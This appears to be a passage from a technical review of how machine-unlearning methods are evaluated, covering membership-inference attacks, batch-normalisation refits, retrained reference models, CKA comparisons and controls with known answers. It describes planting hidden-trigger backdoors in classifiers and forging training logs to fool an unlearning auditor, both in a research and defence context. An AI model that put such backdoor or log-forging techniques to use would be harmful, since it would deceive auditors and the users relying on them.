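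Unlearning that overshoots can make deleted examples easier to identify than they were before. Kurmanji and colleagues saw this when they used SCRUB to remove 100 images of one CIFAR-10 class and kept the rest. Their simple attack was right 65.33% of the time on the original model and 78.00% after SCRUB. Rewinding SCRUB to an earlier saved version of the model reduced this to 58.67%, compared with 54.00% for a model retrained without those images.

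The likelihood ratio shows why the direction of the error doesn't matter. Suppose unseen outputs for a photograph have a mean of 1, as before, but unlearning pushes the mean down to −3. An output of −2 is 1 away from the unlearned mean and 3 away from the unseen mean, so the ratio is e^4, or about 55, and the probability of past membership is 98%. The model gives the photograph's correct label a probability of only 12%, so someone who looked only at accuracy would conclude that it had forgotten the photograph completely.

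An attack can also miss damage to the model. Georgiev and colleagues note that a model that has become a random classifier would pass U-LiRA, because it treats deleted and unseen images the same way. They propose a score that detects such damage by comparing the model's outputs on each image with those of models that never trained on the forget set.

*Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (Naderloui, Yan and colleagues, 2025) separates the two questions in an evaluation framework called RULI. One attack tests privacy by trying to distinguish examples the model unlearned from examples it never saw. The other tests what the paper calls efficacy by trying to distinguish the unlearned model's outputs from a retrained model's. A random classifier would do well on the first test and fail the second. The second test also needs outputs from retrained models, which an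 outside attacker wouldn't have but a developer could produce.

### Class removal and the choice of comparison images

In class removal, the result of a membership-inference attack can depend on which images are used for comparison. Suppose a developer removes all cats, and the evaluator compares the deleted cat photographs with test photographs of the other nine classes. A reference model retrained without cats mislabels every cat, so it has high losses on cats and mostly low losses on everything else. The simple attack can therefore separate the two groups almost perfectly, even though the model never trained on a cat. Because the attack is detecting the class of the images, its success is not evidence that the cat photographs were in the training data. Gao and colleagues leave membership attacks out of their class-removal experiments for this reason.

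Comparing the deleted cat photographs with cat photographs from the test set avoids the problem. Kurmanji and colleagues probably did this, since a score of 49.33% for the retrained reference would otherwise be hard to explain. The attack then measures only whether the model responds differently to the cat photographs it trained on than to other cat photographs, so a result of 50% doesn't show that the encoder has stopped recognising cats.

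This version can expose an edit that affects only the head. The output that U-LiRA uses can be written in terms of the class scores s as

log(p/(1 − p)) = s_cat − log Σ e^(s_j),

where the sum runs over all classes except cat. If a developer lowers the cat bias by 15, this value falls by exactly 15 for every image. Cats from the training set and cats from the test set keep the same order and the same spacing. An attacker who moves the cut-off by 15 is therefore exactly as accurate as before the edit, although the model no longer labels a single cat correctly.

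The second kind of score would give the opposite impression. A classifier trained on retained and test images learns to associate low loss with training data. After the edit, every cat image has a very high loss, so the classifier would label almost none of them as training data. The score would be close to 0%, which looks excellent if lower is better.

### Certainty about a few people

Accuracy also hides leaks that affect only a few examples. Suppose an attacker examines 1,000 deleted and 1,000 unseen photographs. If the attacker can identify 100 of the deleted ones as training data with certainty and can only guess about the rest, the expected accuracy is 52.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing on every photograph.

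Researchers therefore also report the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate. The evaluator sets the cut-off so strictly that the attack wrongly flags only 1% of unseen examples, then measures the share of deleted examples that the attack catches. Random guessing would catch 1% of them, while the attacker in this example would catch about 11%. For the photograph with means of 2 and 1, the attacker would catch about 9%.

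The measure needs many comparison examples. With 200 unseen images, a 1% false-positive rate means two false positives, so one unusual image can move the cut-off a long way.

Naderloui and colleagues use it as their main measure. They also object to the usual random forget sets, which contain mostly ordinary examples that no model memorises strongly, so they choose vulnerable examples instead. Against an unlearning method based on gradient ascent, their attack, RULI, caught at least 20% of these on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 at a false-positive rate of 1%. For seven-word sequences from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, it caught up to 54%. These figures cover the examples most at risk, so they don't measure how exposed a typical deleted image is. But they suggest that a good result on a random forget set offers little reassurance to someone whose data is unusual.

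### Leakage from the data that stays

Most evaluations attack only the forget set, but unlearning can also expose people who didn't ask for their data to be deleted. When Hayes and colleagues attacked the retained images of dogs, they found that NegGrad+ had made nearly 70% of them easier to identify as training data. Many unlearning methods fine-tune on the retained data, which can make the model overfit to it.

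This matters most when a developer has promised a fixed level of privacy. Differential privacy is such a promise. It usually involves adding noise during training, so that no single example can change the resulting model much. Its budget ε limits every possible attack. If we ignore a small allowance for rare failures,

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate.

With ε = 2, an attack that wrongly flags 1% of unseen examples can catch at most 7.4% of the training examples.

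Gu and colleagues audited models trained in this way after unlearning with SSD, SalUn and one older method. All the deleted examples became safer. But with each method, some retained examples exceeded the budget, and more did when the deleted examples had been the most exposed. This is plausible because the guarantee covers only the original training, not an unlearning method that reuses the retained data without adding noise.

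The number of violations is less certain. Gu and colleagues first state the limit correctly as ln(TPR/FPR) < ε, where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates, but their formal criterion compares the ratio itself with ε. If they used that criterion in their experiments, they counted any ratio above 2 as a violation, although with ε = 2 the guarantee allows ratios up to e² ≈ 7.4. They also estimated each example's ratio from about 250 models trained on it and 250 trained without it, and took the highest ratio over all cut-offs. Eight true positives and one false positive would exceed even the correct limit, and with tens of thousands of examples this will sometimes happen by chance.

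Retraining from scratch can expose retained data too. In *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning*, Fu, Naderloui and colleagues (2026) ran an older attack on retained images before and after full retraining. The share it recognised as training data rose from 80.27% to 90.87% on CIFAR-10 and from 72.30% to 83.43% on Tiny-ImageNet. These figures don't show how often the attack mislabels images that weren't used in training, so part of the rise could come from it labelling more images of every kind as training data. Approximate unlearning wouldn't be the cause of any real increase, because a perfect method would reproduce it.

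Fu and colleagues then built an attack that compares a model's outputs before and after unlearning, and sorts examples into deleted, retained and unseen. On Tiny-ImageNet it classified 95.6% of examples correctly, even though the unlearning method was SISA, which is exact and leaves no trace of the deleted examples in the new model. The attack could still identify them because it also had access to the old model, which was trained on them. Such an attack is a real danger for a company that updates a public service, but its success doesn't show that the unlearned model retains information about the deleted examples. Fu and colleagues distinguish attacks that evaluate unlearning from attacks that demonstrate a threat, and present theirs as the second kind.

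### Batch normalisation and the memorisation of outliers

Batch normalisation makes networks memorise unusual examples more strongly, and these examples are the most exposed to membership-inference attacks. In *Batch Normalization Amplifies Memorization and Privacy Risks*, Doan, Gu and Alouani (2026) trained five convolutional architectures with and without batch normalisation. They gave some training images wrong labels, which a network can learn only by memorising the images. Networks with batch normalisation learned more of the wrong labels on all four data sets, and this remained true among networks with similar test performance.

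They then attacked the networks with LiRA and scored the attack by the area under its ROC curve (AUC), the probability that it ranks a random training example above a random unseen one. With batch normalisation, the AUC was on average at least 3% higher when 1% of the training data were outliers, and at least 4% higher when 5% were. The attack also identified more training examples at low false-positive rates.

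Doan and colleagues explain the effect through the layer's scale γ and the standard deviation σ of the batch. The layer multiplies each channel by γ/σ. This factor applies once when the gradient passes back to the preceding weights, and again when the updated weights produce a new output. Each training step can therefore raise the model's score for an outlier's given label by up to (γ/σ)² times as much as it would without the layer, or 2.25 times as much if γ/σ is 1.5. Images that the model already labels confidently gain little because they produce almost no gradient.

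The effect is separate from the errors in stored statistics, and refitting those statistics can't remove what the weights have memorised. An evaluator who replaces batch normalisation with another kind of layer to rule out faulty statistics may also change how strongly the network memorises outliers. A lower attack score could then come from weaker memorisation during the original training rather than from unlearning.

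## How reliable is the retrained model as a reference?

Probe gaps and many membership-attack scores depend on a retrained reference model, and many studies train only one. But two retraining runs on the same retain set end with different weights, because the initial weights, batch order and random image cropping differ. Even when all of these are fixed, rounding differences between GPUs can make two runs diverge. The correct standard is therefore the distribution of models that retraining can produce, and one retrained reference is a single sample from it.

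The unlearned model also depends on two random seeds, which are numbers that start the random-number generator. The training seed fixes the random choices in the original training, and the unlearning seed fixes those in the unlearning run.

### One trained model, many unlearning runs

Researchers commonly train one original model and repeat only the unlearning. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the Importance of Multiple Training Seeds for Evaluating Machine Unlearning*, tested this practice on ResNet-18 image classifiers with 75 training seeds and ten unlearning seeds for each. If an evaluator uses I training seeds and J unlearning runs for each, the variance of the average score is

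(σ²_train + σ²_unlearn / J) / I,

where σ²_train is the variance that comes from the original training and σ²_unlearn the variance that comes from the unlearning run. More unlearning runs shrink only the second term.

For UNSIR's forget accuracy after class removal, the variance averaged 38.6 squared percentage points between trained models and 22.9 between unlearning runs from the same model. The average of ten unlearning runs from one trained model therefore has a typical error of 6.4 points, compared with 2.5 points for one run from each of ten trained models. An evaluator with only one trained model would also underestimate the error, putting it at 1.5 points based on the spread between the ten runs.

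The training seed can determine whether SSD appears to succeed or fail. SSD is deterministic, so it always gives the same result for the same trained model, and earlier studies ran it once. Across training seeds, its forget accuracy had an average variance of 455, or a standard deviation of about 21 points. SSD would produce a variance of that size if, for example, it left half of the models at 0% forget accuracy and the other half at 43%. An evaluator who tested only one of these models would report either complete forgetting or failure, depending on the seed, and rerunning SSD on the same trained model would seem to confirm the result.

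The figure for SSD warrants some caution because the variance differed greatly between forgotten classes. Lanyon and colleagues also corrected an error in the published SSD code but kept its old settings, which may not suit the corrected version. With the original code, forget accuracy hardly varied, although retain accuracy still had a standard deviation of about 11 points across training seeds. Some methods are much more stable. Random relabelling, for example, gave almost the same forget accuracy every time.

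Estimating average forget accuracy to within one point either way, with 95% confidence, would take about 12 training seeds for bad teaching and about 1,750 for SSD. Cadet and colleagues used ten initialisation seeds, more than most studies, and shared them between the original and retrained models. With SSD's variance, ten seeds would still leave an uncertainty of about 13 points either way.

The retrained references usually varied less in accuracy than the unlearned models did. But two references with the same accuracy can have different features.

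### Measuring the similarity of two encoders

Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kim and colleagues used to compare encoders on ImageNet, gives a similarity score for two sets of features. The evaluator passes the same n images through both encoders and subtracts each encoder's average feature vector. With the results as the rows of matrices X and Y, linear CKA is

CKA(X, Y) = ⟨XXᵀ, YYᵀ⟩ / (‖XXᵀ‖ ‖YYᵀ‖).

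Each entry of XXᵀ is the dot product of two images' feature vectors, so the matrix shows which images the encoder treats as alike. The angle brackets multiply the two matrices entry by entry and sum the results, and the denominator scales the score to between 0 and 1.

Suppose there are four cats, one for each combination of black or white and long or short fur. One encoder has a single feature, 1 for long fur and −1 for short. Another has a single feature for colour. Their CKA is 0 because they group the cats in unrelated ways. A third encoder with both features has a CKA of about 0.71 with each of the other two.

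If the evaluator uses only cat images, CKA compares how the encoders arrange cats relative to one another. Centring removes the cats' average position, so the score doesn't depend on whether the encoders separate cats from dogs. CKA therefore measures something different from a probe.

### Ten retrained models as a yardstick

Yong and colleagues used CKA to check whether unlearned CIFAR-10 models differ from retrained ones more than retrained models differ from each other. They trained ten ResNet-18 references with different seeds and held back another retrained model as a positive control, which a sound test should accept.

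They computed six diagnostics. Two were CKA on the forget images and CKA on the retained images. Two compared the direction in which the average features had moved from the original model with the direction in which retraining moved them. For the last two, they split the forget-image features into the part along the retraining direction and the rest, and computed CKA for each.

To find the normal range for each diagnostic, they drew ten models at random from the ten references, allowing repeats, and built an interval from the pairs. They did this 10,000 times and counted how often a tested model fell outside the interval. A rate of at least 95% counts as "detected", at most 5% as "no signature", and anything between as "inconclusive".

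| Model | CKA, forget images | CKA, retained images | Diagnostics with a "detected" verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out retrained model | 0.800 | 0.926 | 0 of 6 |
| Original | 0.580 | 0.916 | not given |
| POUR-D | 0.630 | 0.891 | 6 of 6 |
| POUR-P | 0.627 | 0.915 | 4 of 6 |
| SSD | 0.603 | 0.897 | 6 of 6 |
| SCRUB | 0.517 | 0.819 | 6 of 6 |
| Boundary Shrink | 0.443 | 0.750 | 6 of 6 |
| Amnesiac unlearning | 0.087 | 0.786 | 6 of 6 |
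| UNSIR | 0.017 | 0.044 | 6 of 6 |

The unlearned models score between 0.017 and 0.630 on forget images, far below the retrained models' interval of 0.777 to 0.836. The choice of reference can't explain a gap this large. The held-out model showed no signature on five diagnostics and was inconclusive on the sixth, where it fell outside the retrained models' interval in 18% of the resamples. This is reassuring, but one control isn't enough to estimate how often the test would wrongly flag a retrained model.

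All the CIFAR-10 models started from weights trained on CIFAR-100. If the ten references shared the same starting weights, they probably resemble one another more than fully independent models would, which would make the interval too narrow. The comparisons on larger data sets used only one retrained reference, and Yong and colleagues treat them as qualitative.

A model is "detected" when it differs from the retrained reference models, which doesn't necessarily mean that it has kept too much information about the forgotten class. UNSIR has the lowest score because it badly damaged the encoder. SCRUB is further from the references than the original model is, although its linear-probe accuracy on the forgotten class almost equals the reference's.

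A result inside the interval doesn't prove that a model has forgotten, either. The original model, which has forgotten nothing, has an average CKA with the references of 0.916 on retained images, within their interval of 0.914 to 0.936. Even on the forget images, it scores about 0.9 in the first three of the four layers that Yong and colleagues examined. They therefore treat the test as one-sided. It can detect a difference from retraining, but finding none doesn't guarantee forgetting or privacy.

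### The same weights from different data

*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) argues that you can't tell from a model's final weights whether it was trained on a given example, because training without that example could have produced the same weights.

Suppose a company must prove that it retrained a model without a customer's photograph. It gives an auditor a log of the batch of images used in each training step and the weights after that step, and the auditor recomputes the steps. A dishonest company could keep its old model and edit the log, replacing each batch that contains the photograph with one that doesn't but has almost the same average gradient. Thudi and colleagues call this forging.

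Large batches make forging easier. If single-image gradients have mean μ and total variance σ², the average over b images has variance σ²/b. By Chebyshev's inequality, this average lies at least ε from μ with probability at most σ²/(bε²). If the average gradients of two batches are both within ε of μ, they differ by at most 2ε. In a small test on handwritten digits, with batches of 1,000 images, forged steps reproduced the logged weights to within about one millionth.

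Later work has weakened the case that data forging is a practical threat. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) measured the errors that arise when someone honestly recomputes a training step on different hardware. Existing forgeries often leave errors several orders of magnitude larger, so an auditor with a strict tolerance would reject them.

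*The Measure of Deception* (Dixit, Hui and Saab, 2025) bounds the volume of data points that could replace a given point while keeping the gradient within a tolerance ε. Under mild assumptions, the bound shrinks as ε^((d − r)/2), where d is the number of input dimensions and r depends on the model. With d = 12 and r = 2, making the tolerance ten times stricter cuts the bound by a factor of 100,000. A random point is therefore very unlikely to be a suitable replacement. But a forger searches for suitable data rather than drawing it at random, so this argument offers weaker protection than the auditor's error check.

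Both replies need evidence about the training process, so neither supports a claim based on the final weights alone. Thudi and colleagues conclude that a company can prove only that it ran a particular procedure, and that this proof requires outside scrutiny. *zkUnlearner* (2025) develops such proofs using zero-knowledge cryptography, which lets a company prove a statement without revealing the underlying data. It also adds defences against two known kinds of forging.

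Thudi and colleagues go too far, however, when they say that their result invalidates defining approximate unlearning as closeness to a retrained model. Forging shows that retraining could produce certain weights, not that it is likely to. They extend the argument to distributions by letting the trainer choose how often to draw each batch, but an honest evaluator fixes an ordinary shuffling rule in advance. Under such a rule, training without cats is extremely unlikely to produce a model that labels 94% of cats correctly. Their objection is stronger for one photograph among 50,000, since models trained with and without it may be almost indistinguishable.

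### Training in several stages

Language models are usually trained in several stages, for instance on general text, then on instructions, then on safe behaviour. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) argue that training in stages can make it impossible for an unlearned model to achieve retrain equivalence, which means that its predictions are within a small tolerance of a retrained model's. Their result covers "local" methods, which use only gradients computed on the forget set.

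Their proof uses linear regression. One model trains on data set A and then B, and another on B and then A. Both then undergo the same gradient ascent on k forget examples, the rows of a matrix X, with step size η. If their weights differ by Δ₀ at the start, after t steps they differ by

Δ_t = (I + (2η/k) XᵀX)ᵗ Δ₀.

Along an eigenvector of (2η/k)XᵀX with eigenvalue 0.1, the difference between the two models' weights grows by 10% per step, so after 50 steps it is 117 times as large. Their predictions also move apart, so after enough steps the two models can't both be close to the same retrained model.

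Each model could instead have its own reference, retrained in the same order of stages. This is sensible, but it doesn't solve the problem with gradient ascent, because the difference between the two references is fixed while the difference between the unlearned models keeps growing. The formula also holds for any two starting models that differ in these directions, whatever the cause. The theorem is therefore stronger evidence against long runs of gradient ascent than against retraining as a standard.

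Yu and colleagues also fine-tuned five Llama and Qwen language models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on instructions, facts about fictional authors, mathematics and refusals of unsafe requests. They placed the refusals first, second, third or last in the training order, then unlearned them with three local methods. By their published scores, forgetting was slowest in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method when the refusals came last. For the 13-billion-parameter Llama model, the change in mathematics accuracy caused by gradient ascent differed by 24 points between training orders.

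These experiments don't measure distance to a retrained model, and the published scores don't include the spread across training seeds, so part of the 24 points could be ordinary seed variation. The finding that models forget recent material slowly is more convincing because it recurs across models. The argument also doesn't cover methods that use retained data, such as SCRUB, NegGrad+ and retain-only fine-tuning, so it doesn't apply to most of the image results in earlier sections.

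### Why output scores can't prove forgetting

Comparing outputs with the reference instead of weights can't establish forgetting either, as Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Forgetting by Rewriting*. They take any model, even a perfect retrained reference, add all the original model's features to its hidden layer, and connect them to the output with weights of zero. The outputs stay the same for every possible input, whereas Yong's earlier theorem guarantees identical outputs only on the training images. Every output score therefore stays the same too, but a linear probe can recover whatever it could recover from the original model.

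Like Yong's construction, this one is artificial and doesn't show that ordinary methods hide data this way. Anyone inspecting the weights would also notice the unused features.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues used 14 methods to remove the digit 3 from small networks, then compared several layers with those of five retrained models. Nearly every method had at most 0.6% forget accuracy, but no approximate method matched the retrained range on every probe. This mismatch is weaker evidence than it seems, because if the range runs from the lowest to the highest of five scores, a sixth retrained model has a one-in-three chance of falling outside it on any single probe. Better evidence comes from the trivial method of deleting the output for "3", which passed the output test but left every hidden layer unchanged.

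They also show that proof is possible for models built differently. Their "written" networks use fixed features and fit the rest by exact formulas, so a developer can subtract the deleted data's share from stored sums and recheck the few choices that might change. In 2,400 deletion requests, the result matched retraining up to rounding error. These networks are less accurate, however, reaching 49% on CIFAR-10 when no feature comes from training data. Features from a large pretrained network raise this to 98%, but the guarantee then doesn't cover the data used to learn those features.

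### What the comparison can still show

A comparison with retraining can still give strong evidence that a method has missed its target, if the evaluator knows how much the references vary. Suppose n references have scores with mean m and standard deviation s, and the scores are roughly normally distributed. The table gives the range that would contain another retrained model's score 95% of the time.

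| Number of references | Expected range for another retrained model |
|---|---|
| 2 | m ± 15.6s |
| 3 | m ± 5.0s |
| 5 | m ± 3.0s |
| 10 | m ± 2.4s |

Two retrained models are almost useless for judging a small gap, and one gives no estimate of the spread. Increasing the number from three to five helps much more than increasing it from five to ten. Large gaps, like those in Yong's CKA scores on forget images, don't need such precision.

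Using more retrained models as references doesn't help if retraining is the wrong target. Bhattacharjee and colleagues planted a backdoor in CIFAR-10 classifiers by adding a hidden trigger to 1% of the training images and giving them false labels. They assumed that the defender had found only a tenth of the poisoned images. After retraining without those images, the attack still worked 76% to 100% of the time, depending on the trigger, because the other poisoned images were still in the training data. A model that matched this reference perfectly would still have the backdoor.

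An edit to the last layer cut the attack's success rate to between 1.5% and 7.8%, far better than retraining did. One further training step on 120 clean and 8 poisoned images raised it back to between 76% and 100%. A model trained only on clean data stayed at 1% to 2% after the same step, and the comparison with that model exposed the surviving trigger.

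## Which controls separate a measurement failure from an encoder failure?

A forget accuracy of 0% has at least four possible explanations: bad running statistics, an edited head, a ruined network or successful unlearning. Distinguishing them requires a sequence of tests, and the order matters because some tests give misleading results until an earlier one has ruled out a simpler explanation.

### Seven steps

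1. State the goal, and fix the scores, margins and assumed attacker before testing. Influence removal needs a retrained reference, while concept removal needs a limit on what someone could recover. The same probe accuracy can meet one goal and miss the other.
2. Run the model exactly as released and reproduce its published scores. If they don't match, the evaluator may have prepared the images wrongly or used a different forget set, and later changes in the scores would mean little.
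3. Refit the running statistics on retained data. Before and after, compute a hash of the trainable weights, which is a short fingerprint that changes if any weight does. Shen and Li also hash the statistics, and their program stops if the first hash changes or the second doesn't. The second check catches a refit that silently did nothing.
4. Score the model again on the same images. Any change now comes from the statistics, because nothing else differs.
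5. Train a linear probe on the frozen features twice, once with the shipped statistics and once with the refitted ones. The head alone can keep forget accuracy at zero, so the evaluator has to test the features directly.
6. Put several retrained models through steps 3 to 5. A class can be separable without any training on it, and retraining runs differ, so only the references can show how much separability is normal.
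7. Run a membership-inference attack suited to the task. For class removal, Jawandhia and colleagues compare training and test images of the forgotten class. Scattered examples need a per-example attack such as U-LiRA. Linear probes are little help there: in the federated experiments by Yu and colleagues, they scored near chance for every method.

Language models with LayerNorm or RMSNorm have no running statistics, so an evaluator can skip steps 3 and 4 and needs only one probe in step 5.

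### Why the refit comes before the probe

A probe receives features that have already passed through the network's normalisation layers. If those layers hold the wrong means and variances, some channels may be stuck at zero after the ReLU, and the probe can't use the information they would otherwise carry. Its accuracy on the forgotten class then falls, and an evaluator who probes only the shipped model can't distinguish this drop from one caused by forgetting in the encoder's weights.

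Probing can also damage the model being tested. Suppose the evaluator leaves the encoder in training mode while collecting features from CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. Each batch then updates the running statistics in the batch-normalization layers. With a batch size of 128 and a momentum of 0.1, less than 1% of each shipped value remains after the first 44 of the 391 batches in one pass. The new values also come partly from the forgotten class, because the probe needs labelled images of it. Hashing the weights wouldn't detect these changes, so the evaluator should check the statistics' hash again after probing.

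Probing under both the shipped and the refit statistics shows whether the statistics account for a difference. If the probe detects the class only after the refit, the shipped statistics were obscuring it. If it detects the class equally well under both, the statistics did not affect separability.

### How to refit correctly

The refit should use only retained data. For class removal, this excludes every image of the forgotten class, including test images the model never trained on. Otherwise, the refitted values would partly depend on that class, unlike those of a retrained reference.

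Images used for scoring should stay out of the refit, which would otherwise adapt the model slightly to the images that later judge it.

The mean and variance should be exact for the whole sample. PyTorch offers a shortcut that averages the values from each batch, but the average of the batch variances leaves out the differences between batch means:

total variance = average variance within batches + variance of the batch means.

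Suppose one batch contains the values 0 and 2, and another contains 4 and 6. Each batch has a variance of 1, but all four values together have a variance of 5. PyTorch's small-sample correction would give 2 for each batch, which is still too low. Large shuffled batches make the error much smaller, but the result still depends on which images are in each batch. Shen and Li's exact method gave the same accuracy when they changed the image order or the batch size.

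The refit also has to go through the layers in order, because new statistics in one layer change what the next one receives.

The images must go through the original training transform (cropping, resizing and flipping). MU-Bench's training script enlarges a random part of each photograph and sometimes flips it, whereas for scoring the benchmark resizes the whole photograph and keeps the centre. Shen and Li found that a configuration file in the release did not match the training script. They followed the script because it had produced the shipped statistics.

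### Shen and Li's own error

In an earlier version of their study, Shen and Li refitted the statistics on images prepared for scoring. This is an easy mistake, since the model will be scored on images prepared the same way. They noticed it when they refitted the statistics of the original CIFAR-100 model, from which no data had been removed. Its test accuracy should have barely changed, but it fell by 2.550 percentage points. When they refitted the statistics on images prepared with the training transform, it fell by only 0.077 points.

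Another control tested whether the method of accumulating the statistics could have caused the loss. With a running average instead of exact statistics, the result was −2.583 points under the scoring transform and −0.150 under the training transform. The transform therefore mattered far more than the accumulation method.

The largest average shift for any method was bad teaching's rise in forget accuracy, and correcting the transform cut it from 5.02 to 2.47 points. The correction also reversed NegGrad's average shift in forget accuracy, from −1.03 to +0.83 points, and eliminated random relabelling's apparent loss of 3.54 points in retain accuracy.

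Subtracting the untouched model's error of −2.550 points from the other results wouldn't have corrected them. One unlearned model had gained 4.130 points of test accuracy under the wrong transform. The subtraction would have raised that gain to 6.680, but a correct refit gave 2.827. An evaluator who finds an error in a control therefore has to fix the procedure and run everything again.

### Controls with known answers

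The untouched model was a useful control because Shen and Li knew in advance what a correct test should find. Other controls work the same way, and each can expose different mistakes.

Testing a score on a model with nothing removed can also show that the score is unsuitable. Shen and Li tried to measure how far a refit moved unlearned models along a direction associated with forgetting. The average movement was 0.0191 for the unlearned models but 0.0642 for the untouched one. They discarded the measure because it evidently responded to something other than unlearning.

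A model retrained without the deleted data should pass any test of influence removal. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Deletion You Can Check*, used such models to test membership attacks on language models. They fine-tuned small models on 1,000 documents, then repeated the fine-tuning without 200 of them. The retrained models had never been fine-tuned on those 200, so an attack shouldn't distinguish them from comparison documents, and its AUC should be about 0.5. On the BookMIA data set, the AUC was as low as 0.122.

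The choice of comparison documents caused the problem. BookMIA's labels indicate whether a text was probably in a model's original training data, and the forgotten and comparison documents had different labels. When Gulati and Wunder replaced the comparison documents in one of the two BookMIA experiments with unused ones from the same pool as the forgotten documents, the AUC for the retrained models rose from 0.257 to 0.523. They tried this only after seeing the problem, and with only one language model, but the change is large enough to make the mismatch a convincing explanation.

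Shuffling the labels should reduce accuracy to chance, which is 1% with 100 classes and 10% with ten. Shen and Li's scoring programs came close, at 0.82% and 10.35%. A much higher result would suggest that the program had access to the answers, for example because a probe's training data included test images.

A network without batch normalisation, like the control in *The BatchNorm Illusion*, has nothing to refit. If its scores change anyway, the evaluator has probably changed something else by accident, such as the images. This control can't show whether the refit itself uses the right transform.

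The remaining control checks whether a test can detect an effect of known size that the evaluator has planted. For tests of the encoder in class removal, a simple way to plant one is to edit only the head of the original model, which Gao and colleagues showed can make forget accuracy negligible. The encoder is unchanged, so a useful probe should find more information about the removed class there than in the retrained references.

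*Forget the Data, Keep the Capability* checked whether a membership test could detect a deliberate leak. For each removed image, the test ranks the model's loss among those of comparison models that never trained on the image. Without a leak, the expected average rank is 0.5. When the paper added a branch trained on the removed images, the average fell from 0.500 to 0.100, the lowest value possible with five comparison models. This shows that the test can detect a large leak, but not how small a leak it can detect.

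Controls also have to be able to fail. In an early control, Shen and Li planted an effect of exactly zero and found nothing, as they had hoped. They later realised that their rule could not have produced a positive result there, whatever the data, so they had learned almost nothing about false alarms.

### "No effect" and "could not tell"

An equivalence test can separate a negligible difference from a test that is too weak. The evaluator first chooses the smallest difference that would matter, then computes a 90% confidence interval for the observed difference. There are three possible outcomes:

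- The interval lies entirely inside the margin, so the results are equivalent for this purpose.
- The interval lies entirely outside the margin, so there is a difference large enough to matter.
- The interval crosses the edge of the margin, so the test could not tell.

Suppose an evaluator removes each of ten classes in turn and compares an unlearned model's probe accuracy with the reference's. The average difference is 1 point, and the equivalence margin is 5 points either way. If the differences have a standard deviation of 4 points across classes, the confidence interval runs from −1.3 to 3.3, so the models count as equivalent. If the standard deviation is 13 points, the interval runs from −6.5 to 8.5, and the evaluator can't say whether the models differ by an important amount.

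Habbati and colleagues were in the second situation with prototype recovery on CIFAR-100, so they relied on the linear probe, which varied less.

This weakness can be measured directly by planting known effects. Shen and Li shifted the bad-teaching results so that their true average was first zero and then 3 points. The intervals were −2.59 to 2.59 and 0.41 to 5.59. Both crossed their margin of 1.2 points, so the test would have been inconclusive in either case. Their test of individual models was much more sensitive. It detected a planted shift of 1.5 points in 134 of 150 CIFAR-10 models and a shift of 2 points in all 150.

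A test can also be too sensitive. Shen and Li tested whether changing the statistics altered how differently a model treated removed and unseen images. As a control, they switched between two sets of statistics, both fitted on retained data. Four of eight models showed a statistically significant change, but the changes averaged 0.011, compared with 0.342 when they switched from the shipped statistics to refitted ones. Counting significant results would have made a trivial difference look serious, so evaluators should also report effect sizes.

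The margin needs a justification. Habbati and colleagues based their 5-point margin on the variation between seeds. On CIFAR-100, their model with only its early layers trained had a linear-probe accuracy 4.8 points above the retrained reference, and a difference test found strong evidence that the gap was real. An evaluator who accepted any average gap below 5 points would pass this model, although its encoder still separated the class better than the reference's did. The confidence interval has to fit inside the margin, and a margin based on seed variation may still be too wide for the purpose of the deletion.

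### A utility floor

A badly damaged model can pass a test of forgetting because it does poorly on everything. An evaluator therefore needs a utility floor, a minimum accuracy on retained data. The retrained reference model's accuracy on that data is a natural basis for the floor, since exact deletion can also lower accuracy somewhat.

All 40 SVHN models that Shen and Li trained met MU-Bench's rule that forget and test accuracy may differ by at most 5 points, but 19 were far less accurate than their retrained reference. Fourteen of the 19 were twins whose statistics Shen and Li had deliberately frozen, so the share isn't typical of ordinary unlearning. The other five came from standard runs.

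The most extreme failures came from gradient ascent, which diverged on four of five seeds and left each of those models with more than 15 million non-finite weights. These models were useless, but they passed because their accuracies on forgotten and test images were almost equally low.

The floor has to apply to each model separately. Suppose one seed produces a model that forgets the data but loses half its accuracy, while another produces a model that keeps its accuracy and forgets nothing. Their average results might meet both requirements, although neither model does. Gulati and Wunder therefore require every seed to pass all the tests. If some seeds pass and others fail, they call the method's result inconclusive.

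### Four invented models

In the next example, a developer removes cats from a ten-class image classifier, and the goal is influence removal. The evaluator retrains five models as references. Their column shows the range expected for another retrained model, based on the variation among the five. All accuracies are for test images. The membership attack tries to tell training-set cats from test-set cats, using refitted statistics.

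| Measurement | Original | References | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on cats, shipped | 93% | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Accuracy on cats, refitted | 93% | 0% | 80% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Accuracy on other classes, shipped | 94% | 93–95% | 89% | 94% | 41% | 94% |
| Accuracy on other classes, refitted | 94% | 93–95% | 94% | 94% | 43% | 94% |
| Probe accuracy on cats, shipped | 94% | 74–80% | 71% | 94% | 45% | 77% |
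| Probe accuracy on cats, refitted | 94% | 74–80% | 93% | 94% | 46% | 77% |
| Probe accuracy on other classes, refitted | 94% | 93–95% | 94% | 94% | 47% | 94% |
| Membership attack accuracy | 62% | 48–52% | 61% | 62% | 51% | 50% |
| Verdict | Nothing removed | Standard | Forgetting held in the statistics | Forgetting only in the head | General damage | Agreement with retraining |

The original model's probe accuracy is far above the references' range, so the probe can detect an encoder that has forgotten nothing. Without that gap, the probe results for the other four models would be hard to interpret.

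Model A has both kinds of failure. Its shipped forget accuracy of 2% is a measurement failure, because the same weights label 80% of cats correctly after a refit. The probe also scores above the references' range once the statistics are correct, so the encoder has kept too much. An evaluator who probed only the shipped model would have found 71%, below the whole range, and might have concluded that it forgot more than retraining does. These results don't show how the statistics became wrong, or whether the same method would do this with another seed. None of the released class-removal models that Shen and Li refitted behaved like model A.

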